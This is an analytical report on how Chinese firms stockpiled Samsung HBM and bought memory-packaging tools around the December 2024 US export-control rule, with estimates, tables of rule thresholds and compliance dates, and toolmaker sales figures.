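Samsung made less than half of its 2024 HBM sales in the first half of the year because the business was growing fast. The Korea Times (2024) reported that, on its second-quarter earnings call, the company forecast HBM revenue 3.5 times as high in the second half as in the first. That would put 22 percent of the year's revenue in the first half. The forecast may have been too optimistic, since it relied on rapid growth in HBM3E, and Wang wrote in December that Samsung was still struggling to qualify its most advanced HBM with Nvidia. HBM sales had grown by about 55 percent in the second quarter. If they had kept growing at that rate each quarter, the first half would have brought in 29 percent of the year's revenue.

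The price is the last and weakest assumption. IntuitionLabs gives a long-term contract price of $300 to $400 for a 36-gigabyte HBM3E stack in 2026, or about $8 to $11 per gigabyte. At that rate, a 16-gigabyte HBM2E stack would cost $133 to $178.

| | Low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|
| World HBM revenue in 2024 | $11.9 billion | $16.9 billion |
| Samsung's share | 42.5% | 42.5% |
| Portion earned in the first half | 22% | 29% |
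| Samsung's first-half HBM revenue | $1.1 billion | $2.1 billion |
| China's share | 30% | 30% |
| Chinese purchases | $0.34 billion | $0.63 billion |
| Price per stack | $178 | $133 |
| Stacks | 1.9 million | 4.8 million |

The calculation treats all the Chinese purchases as 16-gigabyte HBM2E. If China's share was 20 percent, the range falls to between 1.3 and 3.2 million stacks. At a lower price of $100 per stack, the low estimate rises to 3.4 million. HBM2E may have been that cheap because it was an old product, although Chinese buyers with no other supplier were in a poor position to bargain.

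The high estimate is probably too high. Figures from Patel and colleagues imply that Samsung shipped about 4.4 million stacks directly to China, excluding the final rush of December 2024. That total also covers the rest of 2024 and any earlier purchases, so the first-half figure was more likely around 2 million.

Samsung's product mix can be used to check the 30 percent figure. Daum's *Samsung projects 15-fold surge in Q2 earnings on AI chip boom* reports that the company said 12-layer HBM3 made up two-thirds of first-half sales. If Samsung meant all HBM sales, HBM2E was at most a third of the total, and Chinese firms must have bought nearly all of it to reach 30 percent. That is possible, but it leaves little room for a Chinese share above 30 percent. If Samsung meant only its HBM3 sales, the two-thirds figure doesn't limit HBM2E's share.

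### Stockpiling or growing demand

Huawei's chip production accounts for part of the buying. Patel and colleagues estimate that the company shipped 507,000 Ascend chips in 2024, mostly the 910B. If a 910B needs four stacks, half as many as the larger 910C, Huawei used about 2 million stacks that year, or about 1 million in six months. Baidu and other designers also used some. Purchases of around 2 million stacks in the first half would have left a surplus of less than 1 million, or under six months' use for Huawei. A company planning to expand might want a reserve of that size, because the stacks take more than half a year to make. Ordinary growth could not explain purchases of 4.8 million stacks, if Chinese firms really bought that many.

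The case for stockpiling is stronger for 2024 as a whole. If China supplied 20 percent of Samsung's HBM revenue, and Samsung had 42.5 percent of the market, Chinese firms bought 8.5 percent of the world's HBM by value. Huawei's estimated output alone would have needed roughly 2 to 3 percent, so Wang's estimate that Chinese AI chips accounted for only about 1 percent of world consumption that year looks too low. Purchases would still have been about three times Huawei's use or more, and other Chinese firms seem unlikely to have used the rest.

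The 20 and 30 percent figures can both be right. If China's share was 30 percent in the first half and 20 percent over the year, and Samsung's sales grew as it had forecast, Chinese firms would have spent twice as much in the second half as in the first. Their share would have fallen only because Samsung's other sales grew faster. A doubling would also fit the timing of the warnings, which became specific to HBM only in June and July.

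Chinese firms were also hoarding other chip parts. Baidu's chip unit, Kunlun, reportedly bought more than three years' supply of logic dies from Samsung (SamMobile, 2025). Patel and colleagues report that Huawei had obtained more than 2.9 million Ascend dies from TSMC in violation of export controls. At four HBM stacks per die, Huawei would need about 11.6 million stacks to use them all. It therefore had a use for far more HBM than it could mount in 2024, and a reason to buy it years early if it feared a ban.

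Samsung's total sales in China are much weaker evidence, although analysts often cite them. They rose 81.6 percent in the first half of 2024, to 32.3 trillion won ($24.1 billion), according to Jo. The Korea Times' *US regulations on China-bound chips to weigh on Samsung Electronics* (2025) says that analysts and industry officials attributed the full-year growth largely to HBM. But the first-half increase was about $10.8 billion, while Samsung's HBM revenue from all customers was probably only $1 billion to $2 billion. Most of the growth must have come from other products, most likely because ordinary memory prices recovered.

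The purchases of early 2024 look like a mixture of growing demand and buying ahead, in unknown proportions. Stockpiling better explains the purchases after July 31, when buyers knew that HBM2E was at risk and a ban seemed only weeks away. Epoch AI estimates that the share of the world's HBM it could not trace to Nvidia, AMD, Google or Amazon rose to about 38 percent in the fourth quarter of 2024, which it considers consistent with reports of Chinese stockpiling. That share also reflects purchases by other chip designers and errors in the estimates. Some of the rise came in December, after the United States had published the rule.

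## December 2024: the HBM rule and the 29 days before it bound

On Monday, December 2, 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security released the rule that ended most lawful sales of HBM to Chinese companies. Exporters did not have to comply until December 31, so Chinese buyers could keep ordering HBM for 29 days after the rule's terms became public.

Under the rule, a seller needs a US license to ship HBM to China, or to a company headquartered there, even if that company takes delivery in another country. The bureau reviews applications for Chinese companies with a presumption of denial, which amounts to a ban. Other companies' operations in China get a presumption of approval. In an example from CSIS, Huawei cannot buy advanced HBM through a subsidiary in Vietnam. The restriction applies to SK Hynix and Samsung under the Foreign Direct Product Rule because both use American equipment to make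 their memory.

The bureau estimated that the HBM controls, the new claims of jurisdiction over foreign-made tools and some added compliance guidance would together bring in only 75 more applications a year.

### What stopped at once

A companion rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security (2024) added the 140 organizations to the Entity List, with no delayed compliance date. Nine of them and seven companies already on the list received a new designation, Footnote 5, which extends US authority to many foreign-made chipmaking tools when one of these 16 companies is involved in the sale. The law firm Covington's summary, *US Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024), lists SMIC affiliates and the chipmakers SwaySure and Pengxinwei (PXW) among the 16.

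| Part of the package | Compliance date |
|---|---|
| Restrictions on the 131 newly listed organizations without Footnote 5 | December 2 |
| Footnote 5 companies: goods already under US authority | December 2 |
| Footnote 5 companies: foreign-made tools newly under US authority | December 31 |
| Warning signs that exporters must check, and the treatment of software keys | December 2 |
| HBM | December 31 |
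| New country-wide controls on tools | December 31 |

Companies added to the Entity List on December 2 could probably keep receiving Samsung's HBM for the rest of the month, unless they faced an older restriction, as Huawei did. An Entity List entry restricts only goods that fall under US authority, and for most buyers Korean HBM came under that authority through the HBM provisions, which did not bind until December 31.

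The savings clause let cargo aboard a carrier on January 6, 2025 arrive until February 3, but only if the goods filled an actual order. Read literally, it covered even cargo loaded in the first days of January, after the compliance date. The clause mattered more for heavy machines than for memory, because a million memory stacks weigh less than a tonne and a seller could fly them from South Korea to China in a day. The clause did not apply to Footnote 5 companies, according to slides that the Bureau of Industry and Security presented a week later.

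### Why HBM got a delay

The bureau could have made the HBM control binding on December 2, because US export control law exempts such rules from the usual requirements for public comment and for a delay before they take effect. The bureau invited comments anyway, but the deadline was January 31, 2025, a month after exporters had to comply.

In a discussion of foreign-made tools, the Bureau of Industry and Security wrote that it had staggered the dates to give companies notice and time to work out which of their products the rule covered. It wanted to do this "where possible consistent with U.S. national security and foreign policy concerns."

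Giving companies time to check whether their products are covered is a good reason to delay compliance for tools. The seller of an etching machine has to compare its speed, precision and features with several technical limits, and some machines meet one limit but not another. The reason is weak for HBM, because the bureau stated in the same document that every HBM stack then in production exceeded the threshold, so Samsung could already tell that its HBM2E was covered.

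Companies outside China had a better case for a delay. Some of them send HBM to packaging plants in China, and the rule's license exception for this trade takes preparation to use. The chip's designer has to buy the memory directly, the seller has to ship it straight to the packaging plant, and distributors cannot take part.

The bureau also expanded an existing general license to cover HBM until December 31, 2026, as ArentFox Schiff's *Summary of BIS's December 5, 2024, Chip Controls* explains. This lets non-Chinese companies continue some assembly and testing work in China. The bureau said the one-year term would give companies time to adjust, although the expiry date was two years away. Covington found another mistake in the general license, which cites the wrong paragraph of the regulations and so, read literally, does not lift the license requirement for HBM.

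None of this required a delay for Chinese buyers. The bureau already distinguished between Chinese and other companies when it reviewed license applications, and it could have set two compliance dates on the same basis. It may have wanted to spare Samsung and SK Hynix a sudden break in signed contracts, since South Korea had no matching control of its own, but the rule does not mention this.

### Why the threshold covers HBM2E

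The rule covers HBM with a "memory bandwidth density" above 2 gigabytes per second per square millimeter. This density is the stack's bandwidth divided by the stack's area, or by the package's area if the stack is inside a package.

The bureau limited bandwidth density rather than total bandwidth to close off a workaround. If it had limited each stack's bandwidth, manufacturers could have sold smaller, slower stacks and let customers put more of them beside each processor. Shrinking a stack reduces its bandwidth density only if the bandwidth falls faster than the area. The definition also includes memory that does not follow the industry's HBM standard if it exceeds the threshold.

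HBM2E exceeds the control's threshold by a wide margin. A stack with a bandwidth of 410 gigabytes per second, the low end for that generation, would fall outside the control only if it occupied at least 205 square millimeters, and HBM packages are much smaller than that. The last column below assumes typical sizes of about 92 square millimeters for HBM2 and 110 for HBM2E.

| Memory | Bandwidth (GB/s) | Area at which density falls to 2 (mm²) | Area at which density falls to 3.3 (mm²) | Density at typical size (GB/s per mm²) |
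|---|---|---|---|---|
| HBM2, slower | 256 | 128 | 78 | 2.8 |
| HBM2, faster | 307 | 154 | 93 | 3.3 |
| HBM2E, slower | 410 | 205 | 124 | 3.7 |
| HBM2E, faster | 461 | 231 | 140 | 4.2 |

The license exception is available only for memory below the 3.3 limit. Slower HBM2 qualifies. Faster HBM2 is so close to the limit that a square millimeter or two of package area determines whether it qualifies. HBM2E does not qualify at either speed.

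Patel and colleagues incorrectly write that the controls applied to "anything more advanced than HBM2E," which would have left HBM2E, the main stockpiled product, legal. CSIS says country-wide controls begin at 3.3, but the license requirement starts at 2. CSIS is still about right that HBM2 can go to China under strict conditions and that HBM2E and later generations cannot. US officials told CSIS that they intended this outcome.

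A Chinese AI chip designer could not get around the ban by switching to HBM2. The exception for HBM2 applies only if the finished chip stays below US performance limits for AI processors and is not packaged at a Chinese facility that produces advanced chips. Huawei could not have used HBM2 bought under the exception to make its Ascend chips.

A more useful gap for Chinese buyers is that the HBM control stops applying once a packaging plant has mounted the memory beside a processor. After that, only the limits on the finished chip apply, so a package that combines a weak processor with good memory may still be legal to export. The trade in desoldered HBM depends on packages that can enter China this way.

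### Which packaging tools the rule covered

The bureau counted 24 new types of tool in the rules. Most are front-end machines, and only a few of the new entries concern stacking or packaging. Of those few, only the TSV etcher, the reveal etcher, and design software for multi-die packages need a license for any destination in China.

The rule covers a TSV etcher only if it etches silicon faster than 7 micrometers a minute, keeps the depth of the holes uniform to within 2 percent across the wafer, and makes holes at least ten times as deep as they are wide. The bureau believes that the last condition separates advanced packaging from older uses of TSVs. HBM meets that condition, since a hole 5 micrometers wide through a die 60 micrometers thick is 12 times as deep as it is wide.

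The speed condition is easier to avoid. A machine that runs at 7 micrometers a minute makes a 60-micrometer hole in about eight and a half minutes, while one that runs at 6 takes ten minutes and falls outside the entry. The bureau was trying to slow mass production without affecting older types of chipmaking, but a factory with enough space could buy more of the slower machines. Patel and colleagues similarly note that manufacturers can run older HBM equipment more slowly without raising costs much.

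The entry for reveal etchers is narrower. It covers only machines that can correct for uneven grinding, can detect when they have reached the copper, and have at least two independent power sources and gas sources. A simpler etcher could still expose the vias but would waste more wafers.

The software entry covers programs for laying out several dies and designing or simulating them together with their package. A company needs this kind of program to place HBM next to a processor. Software is harder to stockpile than memory or machines. The rule treats a license key as the same product as the program it unlocks, so a Chinese customer whose subscription ran out after the compliance date would need a US export license to renew it.

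Bonders, grinders and testers are missing from the country-wide list. Some of them appear in older entries that require no license for most sales to China:

| Equipment | Treatment in the December 2024 rule |
|---|---|
| TSV etchers, reveal etchers and multi-die design software above the technical limits | License needed for all of China |
| Bonders that make many bonds in one operation | Older, weaker entry |
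| Equipment for processing the backs of wafers thinner than 100 micrometers | Older, weaker entry |
| Memory testers | Left out of the weaker entry for testers too |

A thermocompression bonder probably fits the second row, since it makes all the joints between two dies at once. A grinder for HBM dies may fit the third. The rule contains no country-wide control on machines like Hanmi's HBM3 bonders, which agrees with Zakaria's finding that bonding tools were still outside the controls in late 2025. Patel and colleagues, however, describe Hanmi's HBM3 bonders as restricted.

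The weaker entries do matter for the 16 Footnote 5 companies, because the new claim over foreign-made tools covers those entries. Even so, Hanmi could apparently ship a bonder from South Korea to one of these companies without a US license. South Korea is not among the 33 exempt countries, but it belongs to a wider group of close partners for which the bureau asserted control over a shorter list of tools, and bonders are not on that list.

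CSIS points out that the country-wide controls covered South Korean toolmakers' sales even from South Korea. The controls did not cover Japanese toolmakers' sales from Japan, so a Chinese memory factory could still buy TSV etchers there for the HBM step that the rule restricted most clearly.

An American company that knew its bonder was going to a Chinese HBM factory would now need a license, even though the bonder itself is not on the country-wide list. The United States already required a license for nearly anything sent to a Chinese factory that makes advanced memory, and the bureau changed its definition of such memory. The old definition was based on how finely the factory could print circuits, so it did not count the density gained by stacking dies. The new one includes any DRAM with more than 0.288 gigabits per square millimeter of footprint. A 16-gigabyte HBM2E stack holds 128 gigabits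 on about 110 square millimeters, or roughly 1.2 gigabits per square millimeter, four times the limit.

The rule also made it harder for China to build its own back-end machines. Before December 2024, the controls on parts for Chinese toolmakers applied only when the finished tool was for front-end work. The bureau dropped that condition because it feared companies would order parts for a packaging machine and use them in a more sensitive one. According to Covington, a listed part now needs a license even if the tool is for back-end steps. A Chinese company could therefore buy a complete foreign bonder more easily than the American parts to make one.

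### Whether Samsung shipped 7 million stacks in December

Patel and colleagues claim that Samsung sent 7 million HBM stacks to China in the 29 days between the rule's announcement and its enforcement. That is more than half of the 13 million they believe China obtained from all sources. It averages about 240,000 stacks a day, enough for 30,000 Ascend 910Cs.

The passage containing the claim cites no shipping records or company figures for the 7 million stacks. It also wrongly states that the rule spared HBM2E, which would have left buyers of HBM2E with no deadline to beat. Most importantly, it gives two different periods. One sentence puts the 7 million stacks in a "1-month gap," but a few lines later Samsung is exporting as much as possible "in that one quarter," which suggests October to December 2024, three times as long.

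Samsung does not publish its HBM output in stacks, but the revenue and price assumptions used above for the first half of 2024 allow a rough estimate. They imply that Samsung earned $3.9 billion to $5.1 billion from HBM in the second half. At $133 to $178 per 16 gigabytes, that is equivalent to 3.7 to 6.4 million HBM2E stacks in an average month, across all customers and HBM generations. December was probably somewhat above average because the business was growing.

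So 7 million stacks would be more than Samsung's entire HBM output in an average month of that half-year, and much of that output was newer memory for other customers. Samsung could have delivered that many in December only by drawing on a large inventory. Delivery over a full quarter is much more plausible, though 7 million would still be about 36 to 63 percent of output, a large share for an old product.

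HBM takes more than two quarters to make, so stacks delivered in December came from wafers started by about June. The first press report of a possible HBM control appeared on June 11, so Samsung would have had to react almost immediately to raise production in time. More likely, it already had HBM2E on hand or in production. Samsung had struggled to win the best customers, so it could well have built up unsold memory. However, the HBM2E price rises reported in May make it less likely that Samsung had millions of spare stacks.

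Samsung's revenue is a better check on how many stacks it shipped to China than on when it shipped them. Patel and colleagues put all of its direct shipments to China at 11.4 million stacks. At the same prices, these would have cost $1.5 billion to $2 billion, or 21 to 40 percent of Samsung's estimated HBM revenue for 2024 if it sold them all that year. Wang estimated China's share at 20 percent, which is just below that range and would fit comfortably if HBM2E sold for about $100 a stack. Wang was also writing in December, before anyone could have counted that month's sales. The 11.4 million figure is therefore plausible, though probably on the high side.

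Based on Epoch AI's figures, the 7 million stacks would have cost between $0.9 billion and $1.2 billion in the fourth quarter, or 22 to 42 percent of the world's HBM revenue in an average quarter of 2024. China could have bought that much from the roughly 38 percent that Epoch AI could not trace to the big American buyers, but this would have left little for other chip designers unless the market was much larger than average by then.

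Export data and prices are less helpful. Korean customs statistics group HBM with other memory packages, and ordinary memory sales to China are large enough to hide a purchase of about $1 billion. Memory sent through a third country would not count as an export to China. There is also no open-market price for HBM2E. Buyers agree on most HBM prices well in advance, and the terms Samsung gave its Chinese customers that December are not public.

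Samsung's warning of slow AI chip sales in the first quarter of 2025 does not show when the deliveries took place either, since the ban alone would have reduced sales. If China had taken 36 to 63 percent of Samsung's HBM output in the fourth quarter, losing those sales should have caused a severe drop in HBM revenue unless other customers quickly replaced them. Even a severe drop would show only how much China had been buying before the ban, not how much was delivered in December rather than in October or November.

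The evidence supports a surge of several million stacks in the last quarter of 2024. Seven million is possible for the whole quarter, though near the top of what Samsung's sales allow, and unlikely for December alone. The timing affects how much of the surge can be blamed on the delayed compliance date. If Samsung shipped 7 million stacks at an even rate over the quarter, it shipped only about 2.2 million during the 29 days. A rule that took effect immediately would have stopped those, but the other 4.8 million would already have been in China or on their way, bought in response to press reports and official hints.

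## 2023 to 2025: purchases of tools for stacking and packaging memory

The December 2024 rule cut Chinese companies off from imported HBM but still let most of them buy bonders, grinders and testers, the machines that turn DRAM dies into HBM. Buying these machines early protected companies in case a later rule restricted the machines or the companies were added to the Entity List.

There is much less evidence for purchases of stacking and packaging tools than for purchases of HBM or front-end tools. None of the five toolmakers in the congressional investigation specializes in back-end equipment, and customs statistics do not list it separately.

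Even a clean customs figure for chipmaking tools would show little about purchases of bonders, because the market for them is so small. Asia Business Daily reports that Hanmi had 71.2 percent of the world market for HBM thermocompression bonders in the first nine months of 2025, with revenue of $247.7 million. That puts the market at about $350 million for the period. Even if Chinese firms had bought every HBM bonder sold, bonders would have made up less than 1 percent of China's chipmaking-tool imports. The remaining evidence is press reporting on particular buyers and the accounts of the companies that sell to them.

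### CXMT's orders before its HBM was ready

CXMT made die stacking a priority in 2023. By early 2024 it had ordered and received some American and Japanese equipment suitable for assembling and testing HBM, according to Nikkei Asia's *China’s CXMT aims to build country’s first advanced memory chips for AI*. A chip industry executive told Nikkei Asia that CXMT was keen to get this equipment, which export controls did not yet cover, even though its HBM was not ready for mass production.

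This is the best evidence of advance buying for any back-end tool, because it includes both an early purchase and a motive. But a company needs some bonders and testers just to develop a process, and the report does not say whether CXMT bought a few machines for its engineers or enough for a production line. The machines also may not have been idle for long. EE Times China later reported that China's leading DRAM maker had started mass-producing HBM2 in late 2024, two years ahead of schedule.

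Patel and colleagues write that CXMT "stockpiled years of tools in 2024" because it expected to be put on the Entity List. CXMT was not added in December 2024 and was still off the list in September 2025.

Most of those tools were probably for making ordinary DRAM. A listing would have threatened CXMT's supply of every kind of American equipment, so the company had no reason to concentrate on HBM. Patel and colleagues also write that by September 2025 CXMT had not yet built out the tooling to convert its DRAM lines to HBM. Wang, Xie and Patel (2026) estimate in *China’s CXMT Is Set to Challenge DRAM Incumbents* that at the end of 2025 only about 5,000 of the 265,000 wafers CXMT could process each month were for HBM. CXMT may have had a large stock of HBM machines in crates, but no other evidence suggests that it did.

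Some of the DRAM equipment that CXMT received in 2024 may have been equipment it had wanted for two years, rather than equipment it bought out of fear of new controls. The October 2022 rule had interrupted sales of American tools to the company, and Nikkei Asia reports that Applied Materials and Lam were among the suppliers that had received US licenses to ship to it since mid-2023. CXMT has since put a lot of machinery to use, and Wang and colleagues expect its capacity to reach about 350,000 wafers a month by the end of 2026.

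SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron stack their own memory, but in China packaging firms may do much of this work. Patel and colleagues report that two of the largest, JCET and Tongfu, are building capacity to form TSVs and stack dies on wafers from CXMT. Wang and colleagues add that CXMT has worked with Tongfu for some time, and that two smaller packaging and test firms operate next to CXMT's factory in Hefei. These companies must have bought, or be about to buy, etchers, plating tools and bonders that would not appear in a list of CXMT's purchases. However, new capacity on its own is evidence of investment rather than stockpiling.

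The chipmaker XMC, an affiliate of YMTC, bought enough equipment to process about 3,000 wafers a month with hybrid bonding, which joins copper to copper without bumps. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese semiconductor industry gears up for domestic HBM3 production* dates the project's start to around early 2024. XMC was still developing its through-silicon via (TSV) process two years later, so it had bought the bonding equipment well before it could make HBM. The purchase was small and looks more like equipment for a pilot line than a stockpile.

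### Back-end suppliers' sales in China

The most detailed company figures come from DISCO, a Japanese maker of grinders that thin wafers and saws that cut them into dies. The table combines figures from DISCO's *FY2024 Third Quarter Financial Results* (2025) and *FY2025 Third Quarter Financial Results* (2026). Sales in China are total sales multiplied by China's rounded share, so each figure could be off by about half a billion yen.

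| Quarter | Total sales (¥ billion) | China's share | Sales in China (¥ billion) | Events |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apr–Jun 2023 | 54.0 | 35% | 19 | |
| Jul–Sep 2023 | 72.3 | 36% | 26 | Japanese and Dutch controls begin |
| Oct–Dec 2023 | 77.0 | 38% | 29 | US tightens its 2022 rule |
| Jan–Mar 2024 | 104.3 | 34% | 35 | |
| Apr–Jun 2024 | 82.8 | 32% | 26 | First report of a possible HBM control |
| Jul–Sep 2024 | 96.2 | 33% | 32 | Report that HBM2 and later could be covered |
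| Oct–Dec 2024 | 93.6 | 37% | 35 | Rule published; HBM compliance date |
| Jan–Mar 2025 | 120.7 | 27% | 33 | |
| Apr–Jun 2025 | 89.9 | 30% | 27 | Reported halt of Hanmi's exports |
| Jul–Sep 2025 | 104.6 | 28% | 29 | |
| Oct–Dec 2025 | 109.3 | 34% | 37 | |

China's share of DISCO's sales dropped by ten points just after the December 2024 rule took effect, mostly because sales elsewhere jumped by about half rather than because a rush had ended. Sales in China fell by only 6 percent that quarter. DISCO sold about ¥128 billion of goods in China in 2024 and ¥126 billion in 2025. As with total tool imports, such steady buying is evidence against a large idle stock.

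DISCO books a machine as sold only after the customer has inspected and accepted it, so these figures probably leave out grinders still in their crates, which are the machines a stockpile would consist of. DISCO also publishes the value of its shipments. From April 2023 to December 2025 it shipped ¥1,042 billion of goods worldwide and booked ¥1,005 billion in sales, so the value of goods shipped but not yet accepted grew by about ¥37 billion. Even if all those goods were in China, they would equal one strong quarter of DISCO's sales there. This makes a large hidden stock of DISCO machines less likely, though a buyer could still accept a machine and then store it.

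The figures also include sales to foreign companies' factories in China, and they combine machines with the blades and grinding wheels that those machines wear out. DISCO's customers also make power chips and optical chips, so the company's sales in China do not measure spending on HBM.

Evidence of early deliveries in the same months is clearer for front-end suppliers. China's share of Tokyo Electron's sales fell by 8.4 percentage points to 34.3 percent in January to March 2025. In a transcript published by Stock Alarm, the company attributed the fall partly to shipments it had moved up into the previous quarter and partly to a peak in investment by newer customers.

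China's share of sales at Advantest, the Japanese company that leads the market for chip testers, fell to about 34 percent in October to December 2023 from 45 percent a year earlier, according to Communications Today. China's total tool imports were surging in those months, so the decline also doesn't fit a simple account of stockpiling.

A year later, in the quarter of the HBM rule, Advantest's worldwide sales of memory testers rose by about half from the previous quarter, to ¥54.6 billion. Advantest told investors that sales of DRAM testers had increased in both South Korea and China. The timing is consistent with a rush to buy, but the company did not give separate figures for the two countries, and South Korea is where most HBM makers test their products. Advantest (2026) reports that sales of both memory and processor testers in China grew, rather than slumped, in the year to March 2026.

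TOWA's orders and sales come closest to the pattern that advance buying should produce. This Japanese company makes machines that seal chips in resin, a step that HBM also needs. Quartr's *TOWA (6315) Q3 2025 earnings summary* (2025) attributes a 22.6 percent rise in its sales for April to December 2024 mainly to strong shipments to China and higher sales of compression machines and molds. Quartr's *TOWA (6315) Q4 2025 earnings summary* (2025) adds that orders were strong in the first half of the fiscal year (April to September 2024), led by China, and slowed in the second half. The two summaries imply that TOWA's sales in January to March 2025 were nearly a quarter lower than a year earlier.

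Reports of a coming HBM control appeared in June and July, during the strong half-year, but TOWA's Chinese business was already doing well before then. At a Shanghai trade fair in March 2024, its sales director, Muneo Miura, told AEI that every application in China was performing well because of the push for domestic chip production. Quartr attributes the later slowdown to economic trends and uncertainty over US trade policy. If customers had been worried mainly about losing access, that uncertainty would have given them a reason to order sooner.

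New factories explain a good part of all three companies' Chinese sales. Taipei Times (2024) linked China's huge demand for Advantest's testers to the many chip factories and packaging plants due to open there, most of them for mature chips. These plants need grinders, molding machines and testers whether or not they handle HBM.

### The reported halt of Hanmi's bonder exports

In late April 2025, Chinese orders for thermocompression bonders were rising as the country made more HBM2, according to the Korean outlet Money Today. TrendForce's *Hanmi Semiconductor Reportedly Sees Strong TC Bonder Demand from Micron, Chinese Clients* (2025) repeated the report and put Hanmi's share of the market for HBM3E bonders at 90 percent.

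Nineteen days later, TrendForce's *Hanmi Semiconductor Rumored to Halt TC Bonder Exports to China* (2025) cited a claim by EE Times China that Hanmi had told its Chinese customers it would stop shipping bonders to them. There were rumors at the time that Washington would tighten its controls on Chinese HBM production. EE Times China expected a halt to sharply slow the growth of China's HBM capacity and to lower yields, raising the cost of a wafer by nearly 30 percent.

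This claim about private messages comes from one outlet, and TrendForce qualified it with "if confirmed." If Hanmi did stop, no published US rule required it to, since Zakaria found that bonding tools were still uncontrolled in late 2025. Hanmi may have acted under informal pressure, or to please its American customer Micron, which had reportedly just ordered about 50 bonders. A halt would explain why Patel and colleagues describe Hanmi's HBM3 bonders as restricted.

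Chinese customers who heard the rumors in April had a reason to order at once, and neither the order of events nor Hanmi's regional sales rules out a rush. Nearly 90 percent of Hanmi's sales in the first quarter of 2025 came from outside South Korea. Chiang and Chen report in *Hanmi confident in securing all HBM4 equipment orders* that Taiwan accounted for half of its sales in the first half of the year. If the export share held through June, China, Singapore, the United States and all other foreign markets together accounted for at most about 40 percent. China's share was probably much smaller, because Micron has HBM plants or projects in several of those places.

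A complete and lasting halt seems unlikely given later forecasts for CXMT. In June 2026, Wang and colleagues expected its HBM capacity to grow about sixfold during the year, to 30,000 wafers a month. They considered packaging one of CXMT's more manageable problems because it faces fewer export controls there. They probably would not have written that if CXMT had lost its main source of bonders and found no other. CXMT may have bought enough before May 2025, Hanmi may have kept shipping, or other suppliers may have made up the shortfall. ASMPT and Yamaha Robotics each have 5.6 percent of the market, and Korea's SEMES has 13.1 percent.

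### How a stock of tools differs from a stock of memory

A chipmaker can use each HBM stack only once, so a stockpile of memory supports a fixed total number of chips. A stockpile of tools such as bonders supports a certain number of chips per year for as long as the tools last, which can be years.

Unlike finished memory, tools need continuing support after delivery, including spare parts, technicians and, for some machines, a steady supply of materials. Blades and grinding wheels made up 22 percent of DISCO's shipments in the last quarter of 2025, and the company attributed the record shipments of these products partly to how heavily customers were running their machines. Materials can be hard to get even when no government restricts them. SK Hynix has an exclusive arrangement with the Japanese firm Namics for the molding compound that fills the gaps in its stacks, according to Zakaria,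 so a Chinese company copying its method has to develop a compound with someone else.

A factory can also use tools more flexibly than finished stacks. It can run old bonders slowly and buy more of them, or move a grinder from another product to memory, but it cannot upgrade an HBM2E stack. However, a bonder is useless without DRAM dies to stack, while a company with finished stacks needs only processors and a packaging line.

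Owners can use stockpiled memory within weeks, but they must install and validate a stored machine before using it. By then, a new memory generation with taller stacks may require a more precise machine.

### From one bonder to a year of AI chips

A simple calculation gives an idea of how many bonders matter. Suppose that a bonder joins one die every 12 seconds, or 300 an hour, and runs for 600 hours a month. The speed is an assumption, and real machines vary with the bonding method. The steps are then:

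1. The bonder joins 300 × 600 = 180,000 dies a month.
2. With eight DRAM dies on each base die, that is 22,500 stacks.
3. Wang and colleagues model a back-end yield of about 70 percent for CXMT's eight-die HBM3, which leaves 15,750 good stacks a month, or 189,000 a year.
4. At eight stacks per AI chip, as in the 910C, one bonder supports about 23,600 chips a year.

The table below shows the results of changing one assumption at a time. The yield in the last row is based on the assumption that every loss is a failed bond, so four more bonds reduce a 70 percent yield to 59 percent.

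| Case | Dies per hour | Dies per stack | Yield | Good stacks per month | AI chips per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 300 | 8 | 70% | 15,750 | 23,600 |
| Half speed | 150 | 8 | 70% | 7,900 | 11,800 |
| Better yield | 300 | 8 | 90% | 20,250 | 30,400 |
| Taller stacks | 300 | 12 | 59% | 8,800 | 13,200 |

The taller stacks hold half as much memory again, so the last row understates what that bonder contributes.

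In the starting case, about 50 bonders, the size of Micron's order, could produce 9.5 million stacks a year. It would take 23 bonders three years to match the 13 million stacks that Patel and colleagues believe China obtained from abroad. They expected CXMT to make about 2 million stacks in 2026, which would take 11 bonders, or 22 at half speed. A few dozen bonders would therefore be a much larger reserve than CXMT could use soon. They would also be easy to miss in China's import totals.

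For now, CXMT struggles to use the bonders it has. Wang and colleagues consider die stacking its main obstacle because thin dies crack, warp and bond badly, and its supply of good dies is also poor. More machines would not fix either problem. Spare bonders would become useful later if CXMT solved those problems after a new control had cut off further purchases.

### How far Chinese tools could replace imports by late 2026

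Chinese toolmakers have moved quickly into back-end equipment, mostly by adapting their knowledge of etching, deposition and polishing. The Korean article *中 반도체 장비사, 전공정 넘어 후공정까지 국산화 속도* (박유민, 2026) describes where three of them stood in September 2026: Naura, the country's largest toolmaker; AMEC, its leading maker of etchers; and Hwatsing, a polishing specialist. The table adds older information from Zakaria, TrendForce and Tom's Hardware.

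| Step | Chinese supplier | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|
| Etching TSVs | AMEC, Naura | On sale; specifications suit HBM |
| Filling TSVs with copper | Naura | Launched in 2026 |
| Polishing | Hwatsing | Supplied to a Chinese memory maker's HBM line |
| Thinning wafers | Hwatsing | First new tool for advanced memory shipped in early 2026 |
| Cutting dies with plasma | AMEC | In trials at major customers |
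| Thermocompression bonding | PrecisioNext | Unproven in mass production in May 2025 |
| Hybrid bonding | Naura, Maxwell | One Naura machine entering use at a customer |

China needs imports least for TSV etching. AMEC advertises an etcher that makes holes as narrow as 1 micrometer and several hundred micrometers deep, which is more than HBM requires. Zakaria warns that advertised specifications may be exaggerated and throughput lower, but judges that TSVs will not hold CXMT back. If that is right, Chinese factories already had a local supplier for the HBM step that the December 2024 rule restricted most clearly, so they had less reason to stockpile foreign TSV etchers than one might expect from the rule. Japanese etchers also remained available.

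Many of the other products are too new to rely on. Validating a tool after delivery takes three to 24 months, according to 张, so a machine that Hwatsing shipped in the first half of 2026 might not enter regular production until 2028. AMEC has given itself five years to cover at least 70 percent of the types of equipment needed for advanced packaging, partly by buying other companies. Tom's Hardware points out that a memory maker that fills a new line with untried local machines will probably also improve its yields more slowly.

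Chinese toolmakers are weakest in bonding. PrecisioNext was the only Chinese contender in thermocompression bonding when TrendForce described it, and its machines handled a limited set of processes, such as the film-based method Samsung and Micron use. CXMT is reportedly adopting SK Hynix's method for HBM3, although Wang and colleagues consider that unsettled. Naura's hybrid bonders are nominally more advanced, but they suit a way of building memory that Zakaria described in late 2025 as far from adoption. They can't simply replace a Hanmi machine on an existing line.

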